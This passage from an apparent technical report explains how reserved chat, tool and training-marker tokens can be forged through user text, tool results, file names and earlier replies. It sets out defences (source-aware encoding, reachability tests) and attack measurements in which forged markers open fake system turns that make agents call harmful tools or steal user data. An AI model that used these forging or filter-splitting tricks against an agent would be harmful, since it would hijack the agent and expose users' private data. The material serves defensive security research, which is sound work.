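*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that needs no marker token. The researchers trained on text in which some tokens had been replaced with wrong ones at known positions, and added a learned label vector to each token's input vector to indicate whether the token was reliable. This recovered about 40% of the damage, whereas leaving the replaced tokens out of the loss recovered none. The label has no vocabulary entry, so a user cannot type it and the model cannot emit it. The researchers did not use it to mark harmful text, and the serving software would need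 changes to supply the vector.

None of this suits Maini and colleagues, whose decoding method discards the candidate continuations most likely to produce the tag next. If the developer had kept the tag out of the loss, the probability that the method relies on would mean nothing. Since the tag fills about one position in twenty of unsafe text and none of safe text, a well-trained model should give it a probability of roughly

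P(tag next) ≈ 0.05 × P(text is unsafe)

which is enough for ranking candidates. It also means that ordinary sampling would emit the tag about once in twenty tokens of plainly unsafe text. The search as the paper sets it out makes this unlikely but includes no step that forbids it.

The software can block the tag and still use its probability as a signal. At each step, it copies the tag's probability and uses the copy to rank the candidates by safety. It then sets the original to zero, rescales the other probabilities and picks the next token from what remains. If it blocked the tag before copying, the probability would be zero for every candidate, and they would all look equally safe.

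Xhonneux and colleagues similarly compare the probability of their red flag token with a fixed threshold, 0.001 for two of their models and 0.01 for the third. They assume that the provider can examine the model's scores and filter special tokens before the user sees anything, and that even users with extra access see only the scores of non-special tokens. This last condition matters for any service that returns token probabilities to its customers, because a list that included the marker would reveal its name and how likely the model was to produce it.

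Their training also tried to make the token harmless as an input. A second term in the loss pushes the model to continue after the red flag just as the original model would have continued without it, which is the opposite of what conditional training does with a bad marker. But in about half the cases, the researchers hid the harmful request and the start of the reply from the model during this step, so the token alone had to carry the information about the harmful text to come. That probably gives the token some of the effect of a bad marker, so a provider who uses this method has reason to keep the token out of prompts as well as replies.

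## Encoding untrusted text so that it cannot produce the marker

A reserved id protects the marker only if the operator's software never turns outside text into that id. Messages, web pages and tool results sometimes contain the marker's spelling, often for innocent reasons. The software can reject the request, delete the spelling, or keep the characters and encode them as ordinary subwords.

### Reject, delete or re-encode

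Suppose a developer building a chatbot asks a commercial one, with no intent to attack it, "Why does my model print @bad@ after every answer?" Here @bad@ stands in for the spelling of a reserved token.

If the service rejects the request, she gets an error message and no help. Rejection is simple and never lets the marker through, but it works badly for agents. An agent that reads a page about chat templates would have to stop work, and anyone could disrupt a company's automatic email handling by putting the marker in an email. Rejection also lets an attacker discover reserved strings by trying candidates until one fails. This hardly matters for chat markers, because most of them are public, but it could reveal the name of a training marker that a developer wanted to keep private.

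If the service deletes the marker's spelling, the model receives "Why does my model print after every answer?" and has no sign that a word is missing. In the post that Willison shared, Karpathy reported that ChatGPT couldn't repeat the end-of-text marker back to him, and guessed that at best the service was deleting it. In *little bobby endoftext*, the security researcher Carlini describes a chatbot that behaved as if his message didn't contain the end-of-text marker he had typed. Both were guessing at the cause, as any user must when text disappears without notice.

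Deleting markers does more damage when the model edits text than when it answers questions about it. If an agent opens a configuration file containing a chat template, changes one line and saves it, the saved template would be missing its markers. Deletion can even help an attacker. If a keyword filter runs first, "ig@bad@nore" gets past it, and the deletion then joins the two halves into "ignore", the word the filter was meant to catch.

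If the service re-encodes the marker's spelling as ordinary text, the user's question keeps every character and becomes a few tokens longer. The model can then read the marker as text and discuss it, but it may still produce the reserved id by mistake when it tries to quote the marker. Carlini's chatbot ignored the end-of-text marker when he typed it, but when the model produced the marker, the software took it as a command to end the document. An operator can block a training marker in the model's output, but not an end marker, because the software needs it.

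### Why deletion takes more than one pass

A filter that deletes the marker once can create the marker it was supposed to remove. If the marker is @bad@ and a user types "@b@bad@ad@", the filter deletes the @bad@ in the middle, and the remaining "@b" and "ad@" join to form @bad@.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) deals with this problem in a defence against prompt injection. An application supplies its instruction and the outside data as two separate inputs. A program called the front-end puts them into a fixed format, and a model is fine-tuned to follow only the instruction. The format is based on an existing one whose headings consist of three hash signs, one of the words "instruction", "input" and "response", and a colon. *StruQ* replaces these with reserved tokens, using one for the hash signs, one for the colon and one for each of the three words.

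The front-end writes these reserved tokens as text, and the tokenizer then converts their spellings to ids. Any spelling left in the data would therefore become a real delimiter, so the filter has to remove every one. It deletes all the spellings on its list and repeats until a pass changes nothing. Every pass that changes the text also shortens it, so the loop must end, and when it does, none of the listed spellings is left.

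A filter would have to repeat its deletions even if nobody nested a marker inside itself, because deleting one string can complete another. The filter in *StruQ* first deletes the spelling of the token that replaced the hash signs, and then deletes every pair of hash signs. If an attacker writes that spelling with two hash signs in the middle, the first deletion misses it, and the second removes the hash signs, which restores the spelling until the next pass deletes it.

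Chen and colleagues added pairs of hash signs to the list, although they are ordinary text and not reserved tokens, because attackers who used them as a fake delimiter had some success in tests. This may be partly because of how the reserved tokens got their input vectors. Instruction tuning was not enough for the model to learn a new token's vector from scratch, so each vector began as a copy of the one for the text it replaced, then changed during training. The reserved token that replaced the hash signs therefore started with the same vector as ordinary hash signs, and its vector may have stayed close to theirs.

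This extra rule damages honest users' text. Hash signs mark headings in Markdown, a common way of formatting plain text. The filter removes both hash signs from a second-level heading, making it an ordinary line, and two of the three from a third-level heading, making it a top-level heading. Someone who wants a summary probably won't notice, but someone who wants the document back with its spelling corrected will.

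In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues object that this filter gives the same output whether the user typed a marker or nothing, so no later step can recover the original text. Re-encoding the marker as subwords is reversible because decoding them returns the original characters.

### Why the fix belongs at the tokenizer call

Karpathy's comparison with SQL injection helps show where to make the fix. In the classic case, a website looks up customers by pasting a typed name into a database command. Somebody types a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then a command to delete the customer table. The database runs both commands. Programmers can delete or alter the dangerous characters, but this can corrupt names like O'Brien, and missing a single character leaves the site open to attack. It is better to send the command with a blank in it and send the name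 separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so nothing in the name can act as a command.

Like the database's interpreter, the special-token matcher turns characters into control signals. Before it runs, the prompt is only characters, and the operator can stop a marker's spelling from matching only by changing what the user wrote. After it runs, the reserved id is in the sequence, and nothing there shows whether the operator or a user put it in. At the tokenizer call, the software can still know where each piece of text came from and can choose how to encode it without changing any characters.

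Karpathy drew the same conclusion in his post. He wrote that text-encoding functions should never parse strings into special tokens, that separate code should insert those tokens, and that he would abolish the parsing feature. He also guessed that around half of the code in use at the time had bugs of this kind.

Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole interface. They blame prompt injection on passing a model control and data in one string, and they propose two separate inputs instead. But their front-end joins the two inputs into one string before tokenization, so it still needs the filter.

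The comparison is limited because a database stores or compares a name without acting on it, whereas a language model processes the user's words with the same network that processes the control tokens. Correct encoding determines which ids reach the model, but the content of the text can still affect the model's output.

### What the common libraries do by default

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, rejects by default. Its encode function takes two settings, allowed_special and disallowed_special. The first lists the special tokens that the function may convert to their reserved ids, and it starts out empty. The second lists those that should cause an error, and it starts out as all the others. The code's comments justify this default by the risk that someone could use special tokens to trick a model. With the end-of-text marker as input, the settings have these effects:

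| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Encode with default settings | An error |
| Encode with disallowed_special empty | 27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29 |
| Ordinary encoding (encode_ordinary) | The same seven ids |
| Encode with allowed_special set to "all" | 50256 |

The settings apply to all the text in a call. If an operator encodes a whole formatted conversation in one call, the default raises an error on every request because the string contains the template's own markers. Allowing the markers also allows any that the user has forged. Ordinary encoding turns the forged markers into plain text, but it does the same to the template's. The safe pattern is to use `encode_ordinary` on each piece of outside text, as Karpathy recommended, and to add the template's markers as ids, which can be looked up with another function in the library.

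The error message could mislead a hurried developer. It lists several ways to stop the error, and the first, adding the token to allowed_special, also lets untrusted text produce the marker. The second option encodes the marker as normal text.

By default, tiktoken checks text for every registered special token, so it catches a training marker if the developer has registered it as one. It would not check for a marker that exists only in the ordinary vocabulary.

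Hugging Face's tokenizers have the opposite default. According to *Utilities for Tokenizers*, the reference for version 5.8.1 of the company's main library, split_special_tokens is off unless the developer turns it on, so a typed marker becomes its reserved id without any error. According to Willison, the option has existed since August 2023.

The `split_special_tokens` option is easy to confuse with `add_special_tokens`, which only controls whether the tokenizer adds markers of its own, such as one for the start of the text. Turning `add_special_tokens` off does not stop the tokenizer from converting markers that a user typed. In Karpathy's example, the Llama 3 tokenizer put its begin-of-text token, id 128000, in front of his string and converted the end-of-text marker he had typed into id 128001. He recommended setting `add_special_tokens=False` and `split_special_tokens=True` and adding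 special tokens in code, and complained that the option names were confusing.

Most applications call `apply_chat_template`, which takes a list of messages and returns token ids, instead of calling the tokenizer directly. Willison wrote that this method should handle reserved tokens in user input correctly, though he wanted confirmation, and Karpathy also thought it would.

Hugging Face's `apply_chat_template` method does not prevent users from producing a marker by typing it. It first fills in the template, combining the template's markers and the users' words into one string. It then tokenizes that string with `split_special_tokens` at its default, which leaves special-token matching on. Nothing in the string shows which characters came from users, so a typed marker gets the same id as a real one. Hugging Face's official guide, *Chat templates*, calls letting the method do the tokenizing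 "usually the safer option", but it is referring to the risk of accidentally adding the start token twice.

An operator also cannot fix this by turning on split_special_tokens. The method accepts tokenizer settings through its tokenizer_kwargs parameter, but they apply to the whole string, so the option would break up the template's own markers as well as the forged ones. Setting the option when loading the tokenizer has the same effect. The model would then receive a conversation with no real boundaries, the condition that made Llama-3 less cautious in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

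The library also has a method that tokenizes one message at a time, but it still runs the matcher on the user's words. It calls apply_chat_template on the conversation with and without the message and returns the difference.

Mistral's documentation shows how to assemble a conversation into a prompt by alternating the ids for the start and end of the sequence with separately encoded strings. In the older format, those strings still contained the text tags, and reserved ids let the developer move the tags out.

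### The source-aware encoder

Zhan and colleagues give a complete procedure, which they call a source-aware encoder. It requires no training, but the operator must be able to label which parts of a prompt came from outside.

1. The software that assembles the prompt marks each span as trusted or untrusted. The system prompt and the template's own markers are trusted. User messages, retrieved documents and tool results are not.
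2. The operator makes a copy of the tokenizer and removes the special-token matcher from the copy. Everything else stays, including the step that cuts text into word-like pieces and the rules for merging characters.
3. The original tokenizer encodes the trusted spans, so the template's markers become reserved ids.
4. The copy encodes each untrusted span separately. It has no matcher, so it treats a marker's spelling like any other run of characters.
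5. The software joins the lists of ids in their original order and sends the ids to the model.

For the developer's earlier question, the sequence would be the reserved id that starts a user turn, the question in ordinary subwords, including several for @bad@, and the reserved ids that end her turn and start the assistant's. Decoding the sequence returns exactly the text that a normal template call would have produced.

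Because the text is identical, the protection can be lost if the software decodes the ids and passes the string to another component, such as a serving engine that accepts only text. That component will probably run its own tokenizer on the whole string, match @bad@ and produce the reserved id. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the defence "belongs at the tokenizer call rather than in the string". Any component after the encoder has to accept ids. A log that stores only the text can't show whether the reserved id was produced, so an operator who wants to audit the defence should log the ids too.

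Encoding in pieces can make a prompt slightly longer because the tokenizer cannot merge the last character of one span with the first character of the next. Zhan and colleagues compared this approach with encoding the whole prompt at once, using 120 cases each for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Encoding in pieces added at most one token to prompts with no split markers. Prompts with a forged block of four control tokens grew by 16 to 18 tokens on the Qwen model and 31 to 33 on the Llama model. Nearly all of that increase came from the forged markers.

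The researchers also checked every prompt in their experiments, and an operator could automate three of those checks. The decoded prompt must equal the intended text, the untrusted span must contain no reserved id, and the ids outside that span must be the same as without the defence.

### Two shortcuts that fail without an error

Both obvious ways to build the second tokenizer have flaws that are easy to miss. One is to use Hugging Face's split_special_tokens on the untrusted span alone. This avoids damaging the template, but the option does not split added tokens that lack the "special" flag, and it gives no warning.

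The other way is to bypass the matcher by calling the tokenizer's merging algorithm directly. This also skips two steps that prepare the text. The normaliser standardises characters that have more than one encoding. The pre-tokenizer cuts the text into pieces and, in tokenizers that work on bytes, rewrites each byte as a printable substitute character. The merging algorithm recognises only the substitutes, so it silently drops raw characters that aren't among them.

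Zhan and colleagues found that this shortcut lost leading spaces, discarded accents stored as separate characters, and returned an empty list for emoji, so a user who replied with only a thumbs-up would have sent nothing. The fault is easy to miss because a developer would naturally test the function on the markers themselves, which consist of plain English letters and punctuation that it handles correctly. A better test would include French, Arabic, emoji and indented code, and would compare the decoded output with the input byte for byte.

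### When the reserved id is part of the ordinary vocabulary

Removing the matcher is enough as long as the merging rules can't produce a reserved id. That holds when the reserved ids come after the learned vocabulary, as they do in Qwen's tokenizer. Zhan and colleagues found it true of every model they served.

In Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the ids of the five tool-protocol tokens lie inside the base vocabulary, so the tokenizer could emit one while encoding ordinary text, even with no matcher involved. For such cases, the researchers use a constrained encoder, which splits the text into as few vocabulary pieces as possible without using a reserved id.

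For example, the text @bad@ has six gaps around its characters, numbered from 0, before the first @, to 5, after the last. Suppose the vocabulary contains the single characters, the pieces "@b", "ba" and "bad", and the reserved token @bad@. Each piece links two gaps, so "bad" links gap 1 to gap 4. These links form a lattice, and every way of encoding the text is a route through it from gap 0 to gap 5.

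| Route | Tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| @bad@ | 1 | Forbidden, because it uses the reserved id |
| @, bad, @ | 3 | Chosen |
| @b, a, d, @ | 4 | Longer |
| @, ba, d, @ | 4 | Longer |
| @, b, a, d, @ | 5 | Longer |

The encoder doesn't have to list every route, which would take far too long for a real document. It can work from left to right and record the smallest number of tokens c(j) needed to reach each gap j:

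c(0) = 0

c(j) = 1 + the smallest c(i) among all permitted pieces that link gap i to gap j

In the example, c(1) and c(2) are 1, c(3) and c(4) are 2, and c(5) is 3. Tracing back from gap 5 gives the final @, then "bad", then the first @. If the encoder could use the reserved token, c(5) would be 1 and the encoder would output the marker.

Any text can be encoded without reserved tokens if the vocabulary is byte-level, because text is a sequence of bytes and the vocabulary contains all 256 single bytes. On Kimi-K2, the encoder kept all five reserved ids out of the encoded text, and decoding returned the original text exactly.

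The constrained encoder may split harmless text differently from the normal one, because normal tokenizers apply their merging rules in a fixed order of priority rather than looking for the fewest tokens. If the rule that joins "@" and "b" came first in the example, the normal tokenizer would encode "@bad" as "@b", "a" and "d", while the constrained encoder would choose "@" and "bad". The model would then receive the text in pieces that it rarely saw in training. The effect on performance is probably small. Zhan and colleagues cite a finding that another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, kept 93.4% of its performance when researchers split its input at random. An operator could reduce the effect further by using the normal encoding first and switching to the constrained one only for spans that contain a reserved id, although nobody has reported testing that.

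### What the defence costs honest users

For models whose reserved ids lie outside the ordinary vocabulary, encoding untrusted text without the matcher has almost no downside. If an untrusted span contains no marker spelling, the matcher finds nothing in it, so the tokenizer gives the same ids with or without the matcher. Zhan and colleagues confirmed this with the tokenizers of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5. With all three, the encoder changed no token in 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo's banking, workplace-chat and travel environments, which they ran with the attacks switched off, or in 17 tool responses from InjecAgent.

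They also measured how often agents completed 57 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, each repeated three times. Agents completed 69.0% with the defence and 64.9% without it. The defended agents did better by 7.0 and 8.8 points in two of the repeats and worse by 3.5 points in the third, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 13.6 points or more, so on its own it would be weak evidence that the defence does not reduce task completion.

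The token comparison is much stronger evidence. If the tool outputs in these tasks contain the same token ids in both conditions, the agents received the same input, and the 4.1-point gap must come from variation between runs. Zhan and colleagues saw between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes change between identical runs of their attack experiments, even at the setting that always picks the most probable token, because the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on which requests it processes together.

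The encoder does change the text of people who quote markers, such as the developer with the chatbot, because it deliberately splits each marker into several subwords. The benchmark tasks include no questions about chat templates, so they don't show how well models answer hers. Still, this serves her better than rejecting her message or deleting the marker, because the model at least receives her whole question.

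### Encoding a training marker

Zhan and colleagues built and tested their encoder on chat and tool tokens, and nobody has published a test of it on a training marker. The guarantee about ids should carry over, since the encoder works on spellings and ids regardless of what a token means. Their experiments can't show how much protection that guarantee gives against the marked behaviour.

A marker for bad text is easier to protect than a chat marker in one respect, because no legitimate prompt contains it. Every real conversation contains chat markers, so the software has to distinguish the operator's from the user's. The operator can remove the bad marker's entry from the serving tokenizer's matcher for both trusted and untrusted text, and then a mistake in labelling the spans would not let any text produce this token. The software can also search the finished list of ids for the bad marker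 just before the model runs, and refuse to continue if it finds one. This check would not work for chat markers, which belong in the list.

The operator's software places the good marker in front of the text to be generated, so it should both insert the marker by id and encode all outside text without the matcher. If the software instead writes the marker into the prompt as text and turns on split_special_tokens to stop users from producing it, the software's own marker will also be split into subwords. The model would then run without the label that is supposed to make it behave, and the text in the logs would still look correct.

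## Checking every route from untrusted text to the model

A source-aware encoder protects only the text sent through it. Any outside text that goes to the default tokenizer instead can still put a reserved id into the prompt. To check for this, an operator has to trace every route by which outside text enters and test each one on the deployed software.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan and colleagues tested ordinary user messages and tool results as routes to the model in vLLM 0.11.0. They wrote six chat and tool markers into each, and all six reached the model as reserved token ids by both routes.

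### Where outside text enters

Most operators think of user messages first and tool results next. Other routes are easier to overlook because the untrusted text arrives inside something the operator wrote.

Untrusted text can reach the model through retrieved documents. Many applications search a collection of files for passages relevant to the user's question and paste them into the system prompt. If the encoder accepts control tokens anywhere in the system message, it accepts them in those passages too. So the operator has to label text by who wrote it, whatever message it ends up in.

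Retrieved documents may also pass through a separate tokenizer. A text splitter in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, cuts documents into pieces and measures them with tiktoken. By default it uses the vocabulary of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and raises an error at any special token in that vocabulary. GPT-2's only special token is the end-of-text marker, so a document that quotes it would probably stop the indexing job, while a document that quotes @bad@ would go through. The splitter outputs text, which the chat model's tokenizer then reads with its own list of markers, so a document that passed through the splitter without an error can still produce a reserved id.

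File names enter the prompt when an agent lists a folder or an application adds a line such as "The user uploaded report.pdf". Anyone who can email an attachment can choose its name. Windows doesn't allow angle brackets or vertical bars in file names, which rules out most chat markers there, but it would allow a marker such as @bad@.

Tool descriptions come from whoever wrote the tool. When an agent connects to another company's tool, the chat template writes the tool's name, description and parameters into the prompt, often near the top. Some templates use a data format whose encoder may replace angle brackets with numeric codes. This would alter many chat markers but not @bad@, which has no angle brackets.

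Untrusted text can also reach the model through a message's role label. The documentation of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, gives the example of a template that builds a marker by putting brackets around the role's name. An outsider who could choose that name could create a marker without typing the brackets, and searching the request for the complete marker would not find it.

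### The model's earlier replies

Most chat software stores a reply as text. When the user writes again, the application sends the whole conversation back, and the server tokenizes the old replies a second time. A marker that was harmless when the model wrote it can become a reserved id at that point.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write "@b" followed immediately by "ad@". Neither half is a marker, so a filter on user messages removes nothing, and the encoder turns both into ordinary subwords. The model answers with @bad@, also in ordinary subwords. On the next turn, the server encodes that reply with the special-token matcher on, because its own model wrote it, and the matcher produces the reserved id. A web page could try the same thing on an agent by telling it to write the two halves together. If the server relies on the caller to supply the history, the caller can simply invent a reply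 that contains the marker.

Models can also write marker spellings in their replies without any attack. vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.engine.chat_template_safety* documents code that cleans up messages before the engine fills in the template. One function is there because Qwen 3.6 can open a reasoning block and then write a raw tool-call marker without closing the block.

Encoding old replies as untrusted text would close the route, but it would also split the genuine tool-call markers in them, so the model would see its past calls in a form that was rare in training. The operator can avoid this by storing each tool call as structured data, so that the template writes its markers as ids while the rest of the reply goes through the encoder. Another option is to store the ids that the model produced and reuse them without re-encoding the text, so that subwords stay subwords. If the software also blocks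 the bad marker in the output, the stored ids cannot contain it.

### What serving software does by default

Upgrading vLLM may not change the result that Zhan and colleagues got. GitLab's entry on the image-placeholder crash lists it as fixed in version 0.20.0, but doesn't make clear whether that version stopped converting typed markers or only stopped crashing when a placeholder arrives without an image. An operator on a later version should assume the route is open until a test shows otherwise.

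The underlying library still converts reserved token strings in user text. In Yang and colleagues' audit, Hugging Face's template call produced a reserved id from a user's text for all but one of 256 tokenizers.

The newer template engine in llama.cpp provides a partial fix. It can label each string to show whether it came from the user. The finished prompt is then a list of labelled pieces instead of one long string, and the server can switch the matcher off for the user's pieces. But the labelling is optional, and the documentation leaves the decision about parsing to programs such as llama-server, which comes with llama.cpp.

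The labels can also be wrong when a template uses the "join" operation to combine strings, because the result counts as user input only if every part was user input. If a template joins a user's file name to text of its own, the rule would treat the whole string as trusted, including the file name. Simple concatenation keeps the labels separate.

Minja, a small template library designed to fit into projects such as llama.cpp, explicitly does not try to solve the prompt injection risks of chat templates. Operators who use it have to add protection elsewhere.

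### Tool markers that the standard option misses

Many operators will rely only on Hugging Face's split_special_tokens option, which does not split added tokens that lack the "special" flag. Many developers leave this flag off their tool-protocol tokens, probably because it also hides tokens in decoded text, where the software that runs the tools often looks for calls.

Zhan and colleagues measured how common this is. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. For each model, they encoded the spelling of every added token with the option off and then on. If both encodings gave the same single id, the option had left the token intact. They then checked that placing the token's spelling inside a message put its id into the finished prompt.

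The 400 models had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, because many models reuse another's tokenizer. In 33 of the 67, covering 255 models, the option left at least one tool-protocol token exposed to attackers. The number of exposed tokens ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. In four models, the option also left a role marker exposed. Results for some well-known families follow, with reasoning markers included in the tool-protocol count.

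| Models | Added tokens left intact | Of these, tool-protocol tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 | 14 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 (seven models) | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 |

The other audit, by Yang and colleagues, found a similar problem, although it counted differently. It checked every control token that a model's template writes, including role markers. With the option on, typed text could still produce a control token in 84.7% of Qwen-family tokenizers, 81.8% of Nvidia's and 72.2% of DeepSeek's, but in none of Meta's, Google's or OpenAI's.

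An exposed token matters only if models respond to it. Zhan and colleagues tested this with a forged block made entirely of unflagged tool-protocol tokens, which closed the current tool result and opened a fake second one containing the attacker's instruction. They measured the identity gap, which is how far attack success falls when the same forged text reaches the model as ordinary subwords. The gap was 9.4 percentage points for Seed-OSS-36B, 11.7 for Qwen3-8B, 15.7 for GLM-4.5 and 19.9 for Qwen3-32B. An operator who relies on the option does not get this reduction, because the tokens still arrive as reserved ids.

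When both attacks used reserved ids, the fake tool result was much weaker than the forged system turn, with a success rate 18.0 percentage points lower on Qwen3-32B and 50.7 points lower on GLM-4.5. On these models, the option blocks the forged system turn but not the fake tool result. The fake tool result can still be a serious threat on a newer model. Yang and colleagues found that a forged tool result succeeded 66.2% of the time against Qwen-3.8-27B, and 14.5% of the time when its markers arrived as subwords.

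### The reachability test

The check that Zhan and colleagues used for the census can also test a single deployment. It examines only the ids that the model would receive, without an attack or any model output. In the version below, the operator applies it to every field and every service.

1. List the markers. The list should include every added token in the tokenizer file and any reserved id inside the ordinary vocabulary, as in Kimi-K2.
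2. List the fields that can carry outside text and the services that tokenize text.
3. Fill every field with harmless text, send the conversation through each service, and record the ids just before they reach the model. This is the baseline.
4. For each marker and each field, add the marker's spelling to that field alone, with a nonsense word next to it, and record the ids again.
5. Fail the pairing if the marker's id appears only when the spelling is present.
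6. Check that the nonsense word arrived. If the template dropped the field, the marker's absence proves nothing.

In step 5, the operator has to compare counts for markers that the template itself writes, such as the one that opens a user turn, because their ids appear in the baseline too. If the baseline has three user markers and the test prompt has four, the typed spelling produced the extra one. Zhan and colleagues excluded such tokens from their census, so their figures are a lower bound.

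Step 2 takes some searching because one program can tokenize text in several places. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists six in llama-server while describing an unrelated memory fault. They include code infilling, chat templating, token counting, and reranking, in which a model scores documents for relevance. Token counting sends nothing to a model, but reranking passes outside documents directly to one.

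The token ids have to come from the production engine, because it may fill in the template differently from Hugging Face's library on a developer's laptop. A hosted service that accepts only text usually doesn't return token ids, but the billed token count can give a clue, because a marker takes several tokens instead of one when the tokenizer doesn't recognize it as a control token.

Trying each spelling in more than one form is also worthwhile. Yang and colleagues placed markers alone, inside a sentence, between line breaks, and in look-alike Unicode characters. In a larger test they generated 16,415 altered spellings, and 27.3% produced a reserved id with no defence. With split_special_tokens on, 5.1% still did, and the rate on Qwen-3.8-27B was 18.3%. Filters that searched for the exact spellings stopped all of them, so the successful variants probably still contained the intact marker.

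### An example with four markers

For example, an operator might need to test four markers in a conditionally trained model: one that ends a turn, one that opens a tool result, one that opens a reasoning block, and the bad marker @bad@. Only the end-of-turn marker has the special flag. Outside text arrives in six fields: user messages, tool results, retrieved documents, file names, tool descriptions and earlier replies. The chat service tokenizes text separately from a summariser that uses the same model to condense long conversations.

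Testing four markers in six fields on two services takes 48 renderings. Each service also needs one baseline, which brings the total to 50. The test should finish in seconds.

Suppose the chat service encodes user messages, tool results and retrieved documents separately with split_special_tokens on, and treats the other three fields as its own text. The summariser uses the default settings for everything. The test would give these failures:

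| Marker | Chat service, three fields with the option on | Chat service, three other fields | Summariser, six fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of turn | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Start of tool result | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Start of reasoning | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| @bad@ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 12 | 24 |

That is 45 failures out of 48, although the operator has turned on the standard protection for the three most obvious fields. Using the source-aware encoder instead of the option in those fields would remove 9 failures. Using it in the other three fields would remove 12 more, and using it in the summariser would remove the last 24.

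The summariser matters even though no user talks to it directly. If @bad@ made it write bad text, that text would enter the chat as a summary of the conversation so far, and the chat service might well trust it.

### How a behaviour marker shows up

In this example, @bad@ behaves exactly like the tool markers, producing the same single id whether the option is on or off. Its failures are the easiest to recognise because the baseline count is always zero. Adding the special flag would fix only 3 of its 12 failures, whereas removing its entry from the matcher in both services would fix all 12.

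An audit could easily miss the marker for bad text, however. Yang and colleagues collected each model's control tokens by rendering sample conversations and noting which ones the template wrote. That method finds chat markers, but it would miss this one because a chat template never writes it. Zhan and colleagues started from every added token, so their list would include the marker, but they would not count it as a tool-protocol token. An operator who didn't train the model may not know what such a token means, which is a good reason to test every added token, including those with no obvious purpose.

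The test doesn't work for markers written in ordinary words, because they have no reserved id to look for. A nameless token has no spelling to plant in the input, so the operator can only search finished prompts for its id.

### When to repeat the test

The result of a check can change even when the model's weights don't. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer investigated why Kimi-K2's tool calls kept failing in vLLM. One cause was that vLLM discarded, without raising an error, a setting that tells the template to end with the assistant marker, so the model received a malformed prompt. Moonshot AI changed the model's tokenizer configuration file on Hugging Face, and the engineer submitted a change to vLLM. Either change could alter the token ids that the same conversation produces.

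Each new tokenizer file, chat template, engine version, field or service calls for another run of the test. Results from one model may not hold for related models. In the census, GLM-4.6 had the same configuration as GLM-4.5, but Kimi-K2-Thinking left seven tool-protocol tokens exposed and Kimi-K2-Instruct left five. Because the test takes little compute, an operator can run it automatically before every release and block the release if any pairing fails.

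## Measuring how much blocking the reserved token achieves

A deployment that passes the reachability test keeps reserved ids out of outside text, but the characters of a forged marker still reach the model as ordinary subwords. How much this matters depends on whether an attack works through the id or the text. The forged templates of Chang and colleagues contained both. In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping an attack's characters fixed and changing only its token ids.

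### Four versions of one attack

Their main experiment used InjecAgent, in which each case pairs a user's request with a simulated tool response containing an attacker's instruction. The instruction is either to call a harmful tool ("direct harm") or to send out the user's private data ("data stealing"). The researchers drew 400 cases of each type and wrote one forged block for each model family. The block uses four reserved tokens to close the tool result, open a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and reopen a user turn. An attack succeeds if the agent's next output calls the tool the attacker named. In nearly every success, the agent called only that tool and dropped the user's request.

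Each case ran in four versions.

| Condition | How the forged markers reach the model | Characters | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | As reserved ids, the default in common serving software | Same | Shortest |
| Split | As ordinary subwords | Same | 7 to 33 tokens longer than Reserved |
| Matched | As reserved ids, with some ordinary words cut into unusual pieces | Same | Equal to Split |
| Plaintext | No markers, only labels in plain words such as "System:" | Different | Not matched |

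Comparing Reserved with Split might seem to be enough. But splitting a marker removes the reserved id and also lengthens the prompt, and earlier research had found that cutting the same text into different tokens can change a model's behaviour. If attack success fell, the extra tokens could be the cause. The Matched version keeps the reserved ids and adds the same number of tokens as Split by breaking up ordinary words at the start of the tool response. Matched and Split therefore have the same characters and the same length, and the main difference is whether the markers keep their ids. The identity gap is the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between them:

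Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

The Matched control slightly disadvantages the attacker because it breaks words in ways the tokenizer never would, while Split uses the tokenizer's normal encoding of the marker's characters. If the odd pieces confuse the model, they lower the Matched rate and make the gap look smaller than it is.

For each case, the researchers recorded whether the attack succeeded under Matched and under Split. They compared these paired results with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the cases where the two results differ. If the attack succeeds only under Matched in 80 of 400 cases and only under Split in 48, the gap is (80 − 48)/400, or 8 points. If the ids made no difference, each of those 128 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and an imbalance at least as large as 80 to 48 would happen about 0.6% of the time. Because identical runs of the serving software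 can give different outcomes, the researchers ran everything three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was significant in every run.

### What the ids were worth

The identity gap was large on three of the four model families and small on the fourth.

| Model and attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
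| Qwen3-8B, data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5, data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
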